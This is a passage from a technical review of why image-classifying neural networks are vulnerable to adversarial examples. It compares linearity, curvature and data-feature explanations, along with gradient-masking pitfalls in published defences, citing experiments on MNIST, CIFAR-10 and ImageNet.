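This is the best evidence so far that stronger nonlinearity improves robustness, since the gains are large and clean accuracy barely drops. But the ℓ∞ budgets are well below the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used. High powers also shrink small activations and their gradients, so a gradient-free attack would be a useful check for gradient masking.

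The theory doesn't fully explain the gains. In a related test, where networks had to tell even digits from odd ones, Min and Vidal found that the neurons did not learn individual digits, though the theory suggests they would. The hidden features were still more varied than in ReLU networks, which they conjecture explains the robustness. They also note that Frei and colleagues had already constructed a robust ReLU network for clustered data by choosing its constants carefully, although training doesn't find it. So the piecewise linear shape of ReLU does not rule out robustness in this setting. ReLU affects robustness through what the network learns, which also depends on the data and the training.

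Here too, reducing linearity conflicts with ease of training, though less severely. If $p$ is too large, a neuron gives almost no output unless its weights point in almost the same direction as the image, and its gradient vanishes too, so training stalls. Min and Vidal also had to normalise their images, because the output scales with the $p$-th power of the image's length. They have not tried the activation between convolutions. They did put a polynomial ReLU classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network that kept its original activations, and accuracy and robustness again rose with $p$.

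## The view that networks are vulnerable because they are too irregular

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that pockets of adversarial examples are too rare to appear in a test set, but so densely scattered that one lies close to almost every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. If this irregularity is the problem, a network should become more robust as it becomes closer to linear around its images, which seems to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues.

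The main evidence for pockets was that random noise rarely causes errors. On MNIST, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in two sigmoid networks, while adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel made the same networks misclassify every image. But a softmax classifier with no hidden layers gave much the same result. Adversarial changes of 0.062 made it misclassify every image, while noise of 0.1 produced an error rate of only 5%. A linear classifier cannot have pockets, because it assigns each class a single region with flat sides. Noise causes few errors in it because the effects of the individual pixels mostly cancel.

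Pockets don't explain transfer either, because accidental irregularities in one network should not recur in another that learned from different images. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set, computed perturbations against one network and rescaled them to a size of 0.1. These perturbations fooled a network trained on the other half 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size.

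The idea is easier to test when described without the pockets. A network's output may change quickly as the image changes, and the rate of change may also vary from one point to the next. Szegedy and colleagues tried to bound how quickly the output can change.

### Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" gives upper bounds on how much the weights of each AlexNet layer can amplify a change in the layer's input. The bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected ones. Their product is about 790,000, even without allowing for overlapping pooling windows or normalisation layers. If an image's top two scores differ by 10, this bound guarantees the answer only against perturbations with an ℓ2 length below about 0.000009, which is smaller than a change of one brightness level in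 one pixel.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far larger than the network's true constant, because it is accurate only when the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first value by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they multiply both values by only 10. ReLU adds to the overestimate. A network can compute $|x|$ as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each layer's weights have a constant of $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2, but the true constant is 1 because only one of the two units is active at a time.

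Even an accurate Lipschitz constant describes the steepest point, which may not be typical. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a largest local constant about 1,000 times the constant measured empirically. The local constant was large only in a small neighbourhood around each sample. Such localized steepness is better evidence of irregularity than the product for AlexNet.

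Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argue that Lipschitz constants may still make robust networks possible, but that the simple way of bounding them has experimental and theoretical limits. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* mentions the further criticism that forcing the constant to be small may restrict what a network can do.

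A linear function with large weights can have a large Lipschitz constant, so a large constant is not in itself a sign of nonlinearity. Szegedy and colleagues noted that instability can begin in the first convolutional layer. *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations* (Coppola and Lee, 2024) supports this with an experiment on a ResNet-20 that had 92.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Coppola and Lee attacked the network using one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. They then ran it on clean images but replaced some of the first layer's 16 output channels with those from the attacked images. Replacing three particular channels lowered accuracy by 98 percentage points on images that the network had classified correctly, while most other sets of three had little effect. The harmful channels tended to have kernels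 with larger weights. A convolution is linear, so this part of the vulnerability seems to come from steepness rather than irregularity.

### Separating slope from curvature

A second-order expansion of the loss around an image separates the two effects. For a small perturbation $r$,

$$L(x+r)\approx L(x)+g^\top r+\tfrac12\,r^\top H r$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. The gradient gives the slope at the image, and the Hessian describes how the slope changes nearby.

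Under an ℓ∞ budget, the linear term is at most

$$\varepsilon\|g\|_1=\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$$

The FGSM step reaches this value, which is $\varepsilon mn$ with the gradient in place of the weights. If $\nu\ge0$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, the Hessian term is at most $\frac12\varepsilon^2 n\nu$ for an image with $n$ values. The linear term grows with $\varepsilon$ and the Hessian term with $\varepsilon^2$, so slope dominates when the budget is small, but curvature can contribute more as the budget grows.

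Take an image with only two pixels, and suppose that a two-class network's loss near it is

$$L(x+r)=0.5+2r_1+r_2-20\,r_1r_2$$

With cross-entropy loss, the answer changes when the loss passes log 2 (about 0.693). The gradient at the image is (2, 1), so FGSM raises both pixels.

| ε | Perturbation | Linear term | Hessian term | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Both pixels up (FGSM) | 0.03 | −0.002 | 0.528 |
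| 0.01 | First up, second down | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.512 |
| 0.1 | Both pixels up (FGSM) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | First up, second down | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

At $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the slope determines almost all of a perturbation's effect, and FGSM finds the worst perturbation. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the curvature causes FGSM to miss an adversarial example within the budget. An iterative attack with steps of 0.01 starts by raising both pixels, as FGSM does. Once the first pixel has risen by more than 0.05, the gradient for the second changes sign, and the attack turns towards the adversarial example.

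Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used the same expansion to bound the ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation $r^*$ that changes the answer. If the loss has to rise by $c$, and $u$ is the direction of greatest curvature (a vector of length 1), then

$$\rho(\|g\|)\le\|r^*\|\le\rho(|g^\top u|),\qquad\text{where}\quad\rho(s)=\frac{2c}{s+\sqrt{s^2+2\nu c}}$$

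For example, if $c = \|g\| = 1$ and $g^\top u = 0.5$, the smallest successful perturbation has a length between 1 and 2 when there is almost no curvature, and between 0.36 and 0.40 when $\nu = 10$. So for a given slope, more curvature brings the nearest adversarial example closer, at least where the quadratic approximation holds.

Curvature needs a careful definition in a ReLU network. The scores are linear on each piece, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and all the bending happens at the kinks between pieces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compared gradients a short distance $h$ apart:

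$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)}{h}$$

This measures the combined effect of the kinks within that distance. (A smooth activation also has curvature of its own.)

They then took a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on adversarial examples for 20 epochs. The curvature around 100 random test images fell sharply. The table gives robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

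| | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 61.0% | 56.9% |

A single step left the original network classifying more than a third of the images correctly. If the loss had been nearly linear within this budget, one step would have worked almost as well as 20, so this is strong evidence that the slope at the image does not describe the whole neighbourhood. Fine-tuning made the network more robust and made one step nearly as effective as 20.

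### Counting linear pieces along an attack

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so we can count exactly how many linear pieces lie on the straight line between an image and its adversarial version. Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur give an algorithm for this in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. At a ReLU layer, it splits the line wherever a unit's input crosses zero. At a max pooling layer, it splits the line wherever a different value becomes the largest in its window. It then repeats the process on each segment in the next layer. This finds every boundary between pieces, whereas testing points at intervals could miss some.

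Three convolutional networks averaged about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces on the line from a black image to a CIFAR-10 test image.

To test the linear view, Sotoudeh and Thakur used networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They drew one line from each test image to an FGSM image that the network misclassified, and another to a copy with random changes of the same size, then divided the number of linear pieces on each line by its length. The FGSM lines crossed many pieces, whereas under the strictest form of the linear view an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. The FGSM lines also usually had more pieces per unit of length than the random lines. In one comparison of normally trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM to random density was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. The attack direction is therefore more nonlinear than a random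 one for most images, but not by much, and for about a quarter of them it is no more nonlinear.

The number of pieces doesn't measure how sharply the function bends between them, and a thousand tiny bends can add up to an almost straight line. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged this and also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on every piece along the way. The average error was more than 250%, and they concluded that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption.

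That conclusion is too strong. The comparison covers the whole gradient, including changes at right angles to the line, which have no effect on the scores along it. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument depends only on the slope along the attack direction staying fairly steady, as it did in the nearly straight score plots from their maxout network. Still, an attack does not typically stay on one piece, and the gap between FGSM and PGD shows that the bends matter to an attacker.

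Networks trained for robustness with PGD, or with a provable-robustness method called DiffAI, also had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in the image. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness leads to fewer pieces, or something else causes both. To find out, researchers have to reduce the irregularity directly.

### Training networks to be locally linear

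Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did so with curvature regularisation (CURE), which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss during fine-tuning:

$$\|\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\|^2$$

The direction $z$ is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1. Penalising curvature in every direction would take a lot of computation, but only a few directions have high curvature, and the gradient tends to point towards them. In the paper's CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. CURE never trains on the loss of a perturbed image. It needs two gradient computations per step, while adversarial training with a strong attack needs about ten.

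Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, did not rely on a quadratic approximation. They measured the largest error that a linear prediction of the loss makes anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^\top\nabla L(x)\big|$$

No perturbation within the budget can change the loss by more than $|\delta^\top\nabla L(x)|+\gamma$. Their method, the local linearity regulariser (LLR), searches for the perturbation with the largest error and penalises both that error and the slope term there. They replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth version, because the method assumes a smooth loss.

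The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The first robust accuracy comes from each method's original paper, and the clean accuracy and the AutoAttack results come from Croce and Hein.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, original paper | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| CURE | Wide ResNet | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
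| LLR | Wide ResNet | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Wide ResNet | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |

Both of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' networks had a robust accuracy of 0.0% after normal training, so CURE's effect is large, although it lowered clean accuracy by more than ten points. Gradient masking doesn't explain the gain. AutoAttack lowered CURE's original robust accuracy figures by less than three points, about as much as it did for adversarial training, and robust accuracy was 44.5% in an earlier test with a gradient-free attack. LLR was the only one of 49 deterministic models whose robust accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. None of these figures comes with a spread over repeated runs.

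The networks in the table differ in more than their training, so Qin and colleagues also retrained the other methods' networks with the same wide ResNet and softplus activation. Under their strongest attack, which tries every wrong class as a target, robust accuracy was 45.51% for CURE, 49.79% for adversarial training and 52.81% for LLR, about three points above adversarial training.

On the first 1,000 ImageNet test images, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, LLR reached 72.7% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training. LLR took 7 hours to train, and adversarial training took 36. LLR's accuracy advantage disappeared at 16/255, where its robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was almost 13 points lower.

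Qin and colleagues also found that irregularity can make a network look robust when it is not. They adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, $\gamma$ was around 10 and robust accuracy under the strong attack was 0.0%. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ fell to around 0.1 and robust accuracy rose to about 46%. The networks trained against weak attacks had learned a jagged loss surface on which short gradient searches failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. Training that instead used two steps to find and penalise the largest linear error gave a robust accuracy of 44.5%.

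Other methods have since overtaken both regularisers. By 2021, the leaderboard described in *RobustBench* (2020) included a network trained with extra data that had 65.87% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *HERO* (2021) adapts CURE's penalty from pixels to weights to help networks generalise and tolerate low-precision weights, and *The Dark Side* (2022) applies CURE to networks used to find printing problems in chip designs.

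Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took CURE's success as confirmation that lower curvature is the main reason adversarial training works. The experiment shows that penalizing curvature can produce much of the robustness that adversarial training does, but not that the kinks in the network were responsible, because the curvature of the loss also depends on how steep the scores are.

Even a linear classifier can have a curved loss. Suppose one with two classes gives the correct class a probability of 80%, and an attack lowers that class's score by 2 relative to the other's. Based on its gradient, the loss should rise by 0.40, but it rises by 0.82. The scores are linear, so all the curvature comes from the softmax and the logarithm in the loss. Shrinking the weights is one way to reduce the curvature, and it also reduces the slope.

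Qin and colleagues proved a general version of this. With cross-entropy loss, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $e$ is the error of a local quadratic approximation,

$$|\delta^\top\nabla L(x)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\,\big(\gamma+|e|\big)}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.1, $p_y$ is 0.8 and $e$ is negligible, the slope term cannot exceed 0.5. Making the loss locally linear therefore also makes it flatter, and the gain in robustness may come from either change. CURE and LLR are good evidence that a smooth, flat loss around each image improves robustness, but they can't be used to decide between the linear view and this one.

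### Steep and kinked at once

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted networks that do not respond to small changes in the input, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted the loss to be nearly linear close to each image. A network would satisfy both if its output were almost flat around every image and changed sharply between classes, making it locally linear but strongly nonlinear overall.

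Ordinary networks can have both steep slopes and abrupt changes in slope, and an attacker can use both. The ResNet-18 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked had a clean accuracy of about 95%. With perturbations of up to 4/255, a single step along the initial slope lowered accuracy by about 57 points, and following the changes in slope removed nearly all the remaining 38. These figures only approximately separate the two effects, because a change in slope can also make a single step more effective. After adversarial fine-tuning, the difference between the two attacks was only about four points, but robust accuracy was still no higher than 57%, so most of the remaining vulnerability came from the slope.

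Removing every activation and max pooling layer would get rid of the kinks in a network's scores, but the scores could still be steep, as they were in the logistic regression model that FGSM attacked successfully.

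## The view that training and test method matter more than these layers

The linear view and the irregularity view both explain adversarial examples by the shape of the function a network computes. A third view puts more weight on how researchers train and test the network. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training changes robustness far more than swapping one common layer for another. Several unusual layers that seemed to make networks robust had only made the attacks used to test them fail.

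### The effect of adversarial training

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained three kinds of network on MNIST, with and without adversarial training. The table gives their accuracy on clean images and under FGSM at $\varepsilon$ = 0.25.

| Network | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, FGSM | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, FGSM |
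|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, sigmoid | 97.6% | 0% | 92.27% | 81.71% |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 98.1% | 0.41% | 92.29% | 91.04% |
| Convolutional, ReLU and max pooling | 99.35% | 5.62% | 99.32% | 83.83% |

With ordinary training, the networks' accuracy under attack differed by less than six points. Adversarial training raised each network's accuracy under attack by 78 to 91 points.

These gains look larger than they are because the networks were tested with FGSM, the same attack used in training. The same is true of Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network, whose error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They had also enlarged that network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. The new network's average confidence on the adversarial examples it misclassified was still 81.4%.

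Single-step adversarial training can also fail in a way that testing with FGSM cannot reveal. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, studies catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks during this training. Lin attributes this to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which defeat the training attack without making the network robust in general. In one run with perturbations of up to 16/255, the network lost its robustness in the ninth epoch.

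The effect of adversarial training is still large under stronger attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.1% to 87.8%. Their attack was PGD with 100 steps, aimed at a chosen wrong class, which is easier to withstand than an attack that accepts any wrong class. Mądry and colleagues' network, which had a similar clean accuracy, had only 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, so 61.6% probably overstates the ResNet-50's robustness. But even 44.04% is more than 40 points above the 0.7% from ordinary training.

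The method of adversarial training also matters. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) measured about 15% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015 for a variant that relied partly on single-step attacks, compared with over 70% for Mądry and colleagues' version. They also warn that training on ℓ∞ perturbations gives only limited protection against those measured in other norms.

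### Fragile features in the data

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the vulnerability to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y=1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is useful if $yf(x)$ is positive on average, and robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has picked the worst perturbation for each image:

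$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A fragile feature helps a network predict the correct label on unmodified inputs, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training optimizes only for prediction on unmodified inputs, so it does not distinguish fragile features from robust ones.

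A classifier might use two independent measurements to tell two classes apart. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only 0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so it is the more reliable guide to the class. If both are normally distributed, the most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance and predicts the class from the sign of $x_1+40x_2$. This classifier is 98.7% accurate, but an attacker who can change each measurement by 0.2 can reverse the second one's average and cut accuracy to 7.6%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is 84.1% accurate without the attack and 78.8% accurate with it.

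Both classifiers are linear, so neither activations nor linearity can explain the difference between them. The vulnerable one is also the best possible classifier for clean data. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for classes with bell-shaped distributions like these, robust training makes the classifier less sensitive to such small-scale directions, even though they are useful.

To test whether real images contain fragile features, researchers took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a class at random, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the new class. To a person, almost all the new labels look wrong. Yet a new network trained on these images and labels classified 63.3% of unperturbed test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

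A stricter version moved all the images of one class to the same wrong class. The visible content of the images now pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still reached 43.7%. Crawford and colleagues repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help classify normal images.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. For each original image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until it produced nearly the same values as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A network trained normally on the altered images was noticeably more robust. Crawford and colleagues measured the size of the effect in a replication, again under targeted PGD.

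| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary training, altered images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

Changing the data but not the layers or the training method raised robust accuracy at 3/255 by 38 points, but the gain almost disappeared at the usual budget of 8/255. Crawford and colleagues think that fragile features had returned. This is plausible if fragile and robust features are hard to separate, as Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021). They suggest that small patterns that look meaningless alone can be entangled with the patterns that robust features respond to.

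The theory also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that type. So networks with different arrangements of layers can learn the same fragile patterns, though to different degrees.

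Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples may have other causes too, and Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often they do. They trained four copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether adversarial examples against the original also changed the copies' average output. They called an example a bug, meaning a blind spot of one particular network, if it barely changed that output. At 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks moved the output by less than a tenth of the normal difference between the two classes. At 8/255, only 0.2% did.

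These bugs resemble the irregularities in the previous section. When Crawford and colleagues deliberately made examples that fooled only one network, small random changes such as flips and crops returned about 86% of them to the correct class. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But it did not make the features more robust. The average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to change them was 0.013 with or without it, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

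This suggests that irregularity matters mainly at small budgets, and that shared weaknesses matter more at the budgets most papers use. It doesn't prove that the shared weaknesses come from the data, because the copies had the same layers as the original, and a weakness caused by those layers would also have appeared in all of them.

### Layers that spoil the gradient

Some layers make a network look robust only by masking its gradients. Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

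The next table compares accuracy under the first attack with accuracy under an attack adjusted for the layer. The MNIST figures come from *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017), and the CIFAR-10 re-tests come from Athalye and colleagues. None of the figures includes a spread over repeated runs.

| Network | Test | First attack | Re-test |
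|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated sigmoid network | MNIST, FGSM | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| Saturated ReLU network | MNIST, FGSM | 98.0% | 8.4% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 47% | 47% |

When a sigmoid saturates, rounding can reduce its gradient to zero. The sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ has slope $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is about two billionths at $z=20$. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so a small slope alone would not stop it. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds $\sigma(20)$ to exactly 1, so the computed slope is exactly 0. The gradient then has no sign, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

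Nayebi and Ganguli had saturated their networks on purpose. They took the idea from the branches of biological neurons, which often behave like switches, and they wanted to move away from the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed. They added a penalty to the loss for every unit whose input was outside the flat part of its activation:

$$\lambda\sum_{l}\sum_{i}\phi_c(h_i^l)$$

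Here $h_i^l$ is the input to unit $i$ of layer $l$, and $\phi_c$ is the slope for a sigmoid and $\max(0,z)$ for a ReLU. Without adversarial training, the saturated networks kept between 94.43% and 98.45% accuracy under FGSM at 0.25, more than the adversarially trained networks did. The convolutional network kept the most, 98.45%, and its clean accuracy was 99.33%.

Brendel and Bethge rebuilt the two fully connected versions and got similar results at first, with clean accuracies of 97.2% and 98.1%. They then found that in the sigmoid network, every entry of the gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images, so the attack had not changed those images. When they computed the gradient with less steep sigmoids but tested the perturbed images on the original network, accuracy fell to 1.7%. In the ReLU network, the softmax had saturated, and a similar correction worked.

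They did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's code and did not test a convolutional network, so they could not be certain that the original networks would fail the same way. Nayebi and Ganguli had also reported robustness to iterative attacks, but those attacks also rely on derivatives, so that result does not rule out the same problem.

Thermometer encoding, which was meant to break the linearity of networks, turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, while 0.71 becomes 1111111000. Because the code changes only in jumps, its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the gradient doesn't show that a small change in the pixel can still alter the code.

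Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's steps with ramps to calculate the gradient, then tested the result with the real encoding. The encoded network with adversarial training did worse than a network with adversarial training alone, because the encoded network had trained against the weaker attack. The encoding broke local linearity but did not measurably improve robustness.

An activation inside the network can also have jumps. A k-winners-take-all activation keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With $k$ = 1, the values (1, 0.99) become (1, 0), but (1, 1.01) become (0, 1.01). Raising the second value by 0.02 switches the first unit off and the second on, and the gradient at (1, 0.99) does not reflect this jump.

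Randomness makes a gradient unreliable because each pass through the network gives a different one. Suppose the gradient for one pixel averages 1 across passes, with a standard deviation of 3, and follows a bell curve. A single pass then gives the correct sign only 63% of the time, while the average of ten passes gives it 85% of the time.

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed a random layer that works like dropout but is more likely to keep large values. It draws values with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their size, and sets any value it never draws to zero. With four draws from the small network's pooled values earlier, (1.8, 0.4, 1.8, 0), the layer keeps each 1.8 91% of the time and the 0.4 34% of the time. It divides each kept value by its probability of being kept, which leaves the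 average unchanged, so designers can add the layer to a trained network without retraining.

Dhillon and colleagues tested pruning on a ResNet-20 that had 89.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding pruning to an adversarially trained version of the network raised accuracy under FGSM by 7.8 points when pixels could change by 16 of 256 brightness levels, and by 7.9 points at 32 levels, while clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.1%.

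Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten passes at each step and corrected a numerical error caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. Under this attack, the accuracy of pruning without adversarial training was 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. Dhillon and colleagues had already plotted results for an iterative attack with averaged gradients, which they described as computationally demanding and noisy, although Athalye and colleagues write that they tested only a single gradient step. Using several steps and averaging therefore does not guarantee a strong attack.

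### Dropout left on at test time

Dropout can add the same kind of randomness if it stays on when the network classifies images. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed this as a defence, with separately chosen dropout rates for training and testing. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) points out that defensive dropout, unlike stochastic activation pruning, drops large and small values equally often and is also active in training. The defence assumes an attacker who knows the network and both rates, but this attacker does not know which units will be off in a given pass, so a fair test has to average over dropout masks.

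Simple tests can make the method look very effective. *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses* (2020) reports 79% accuracy under FGSM with dropout left on, compared with 23% for the baseline model, while clean accuracy fell only from 98% to 96%. The rates for the three dropout layers, 45%, 3% and 7.5%, came from a search that took accuracy on adversarial images into account. Because the search tuned the rates against a one-step attack, they probably suit that attack in particular.

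Dhillon and colleagues found no such benefit from dropout when they averaged the attack's gradient over dropout masks. Their networks trained with dropout were about as accurate under FGSM as the network trained without it, whether dropout was on or off during the test. When they added dropout only at test time, low rates made little difference for small perturbations, and accuracy fell quickly for larger ones. They suspect that training with dropout makes the network compute nearly the same function under every mask. If so, a single perturbation would work under most masks.

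The two experiments used different networks, so the attack may not fully explain why one showed a gain of 56 points and the other showed none. Both used FGSM, and neither shows how well dropout would hold up against a strong iterative attack that averages over dropout masks.

### Checks for a layer ablation

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of its gradients:

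- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not produce many more successes.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its original evaluation, where the adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack. The third sign is easy to check when pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can keep more than 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. A higher measured accuracy means that the attack is too weak.

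A network can pass all five checks and still appear robust because of a bad gradient. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that their list might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had come to treat the list as sufficient proof. They were mainly concerned with defences that inject random noise.

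A better safeguard is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the finished network's layers. Athalye and colleagues also recommend running several attacks and keeping the worst result for each image, as AutoAttack does. If one attack succeeds on half the images and another succeeds on the other half, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but together they leave 0%. If a layer is random, researchers must also state what counts as a successful attack. An image that the network classifies correctly in 70% of passes has only a 3% chance of being classified correctly ten times in a row.

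An ablation needs checks for gradient masking on both networks, because the removed layer may have been masking the gradient. Removing a saturated activation could restore a usable gradient and lower the measured robust accuracy even if the network had become no easier to fool. Testing each version on adversarial examples made for the other can help reveal this. Both versions also need the same training, unless the aim is to study deletion alone. Clean accuracy is needed to distinguish a change in robustness from a general loss of accuracy, and repeated runs are needed to distinguish it from chance.

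### Architecture under strong attacks

The failures above show that certain layers did not deliver what their designers claimed, but they don't show that layers have no effect. Under Ilyas and colleagues' theory, layers could still have one, since the architecture influences which of the available features a network learns. Min and Vidal's polynomial ReLU also suggests an effect, because it made small, fully connected networks much more robust without adversarial training.

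A controlled test has to vary the layer, hold adversarial training fixed, and use a strong attack. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) did this for activations in a ResNet-18 and a wide ResNet. They used smooth activations with adjustable curvature, measured by the largest absolute second derivative, $\max|\sigma''|$. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose with curvature, peaked when $\max|\sigma''|$ was between 4 and 10, and then declined. The pattern held for three adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and appeared again on CIFAR-100.

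The study is good evidence that the choice of activation still matters when the attack is strong. The wide ResNet was slightly more robust than the ResNet-18, so other parts of the architecture mattered too. Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once because of the computation required, so small differences between neighbouring settings are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to produce the same rise and fall so many times. All their networks had adversarial training, so the results don't show whether the same activations would help a network trained only on clean images.

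## What happens when activations are removed

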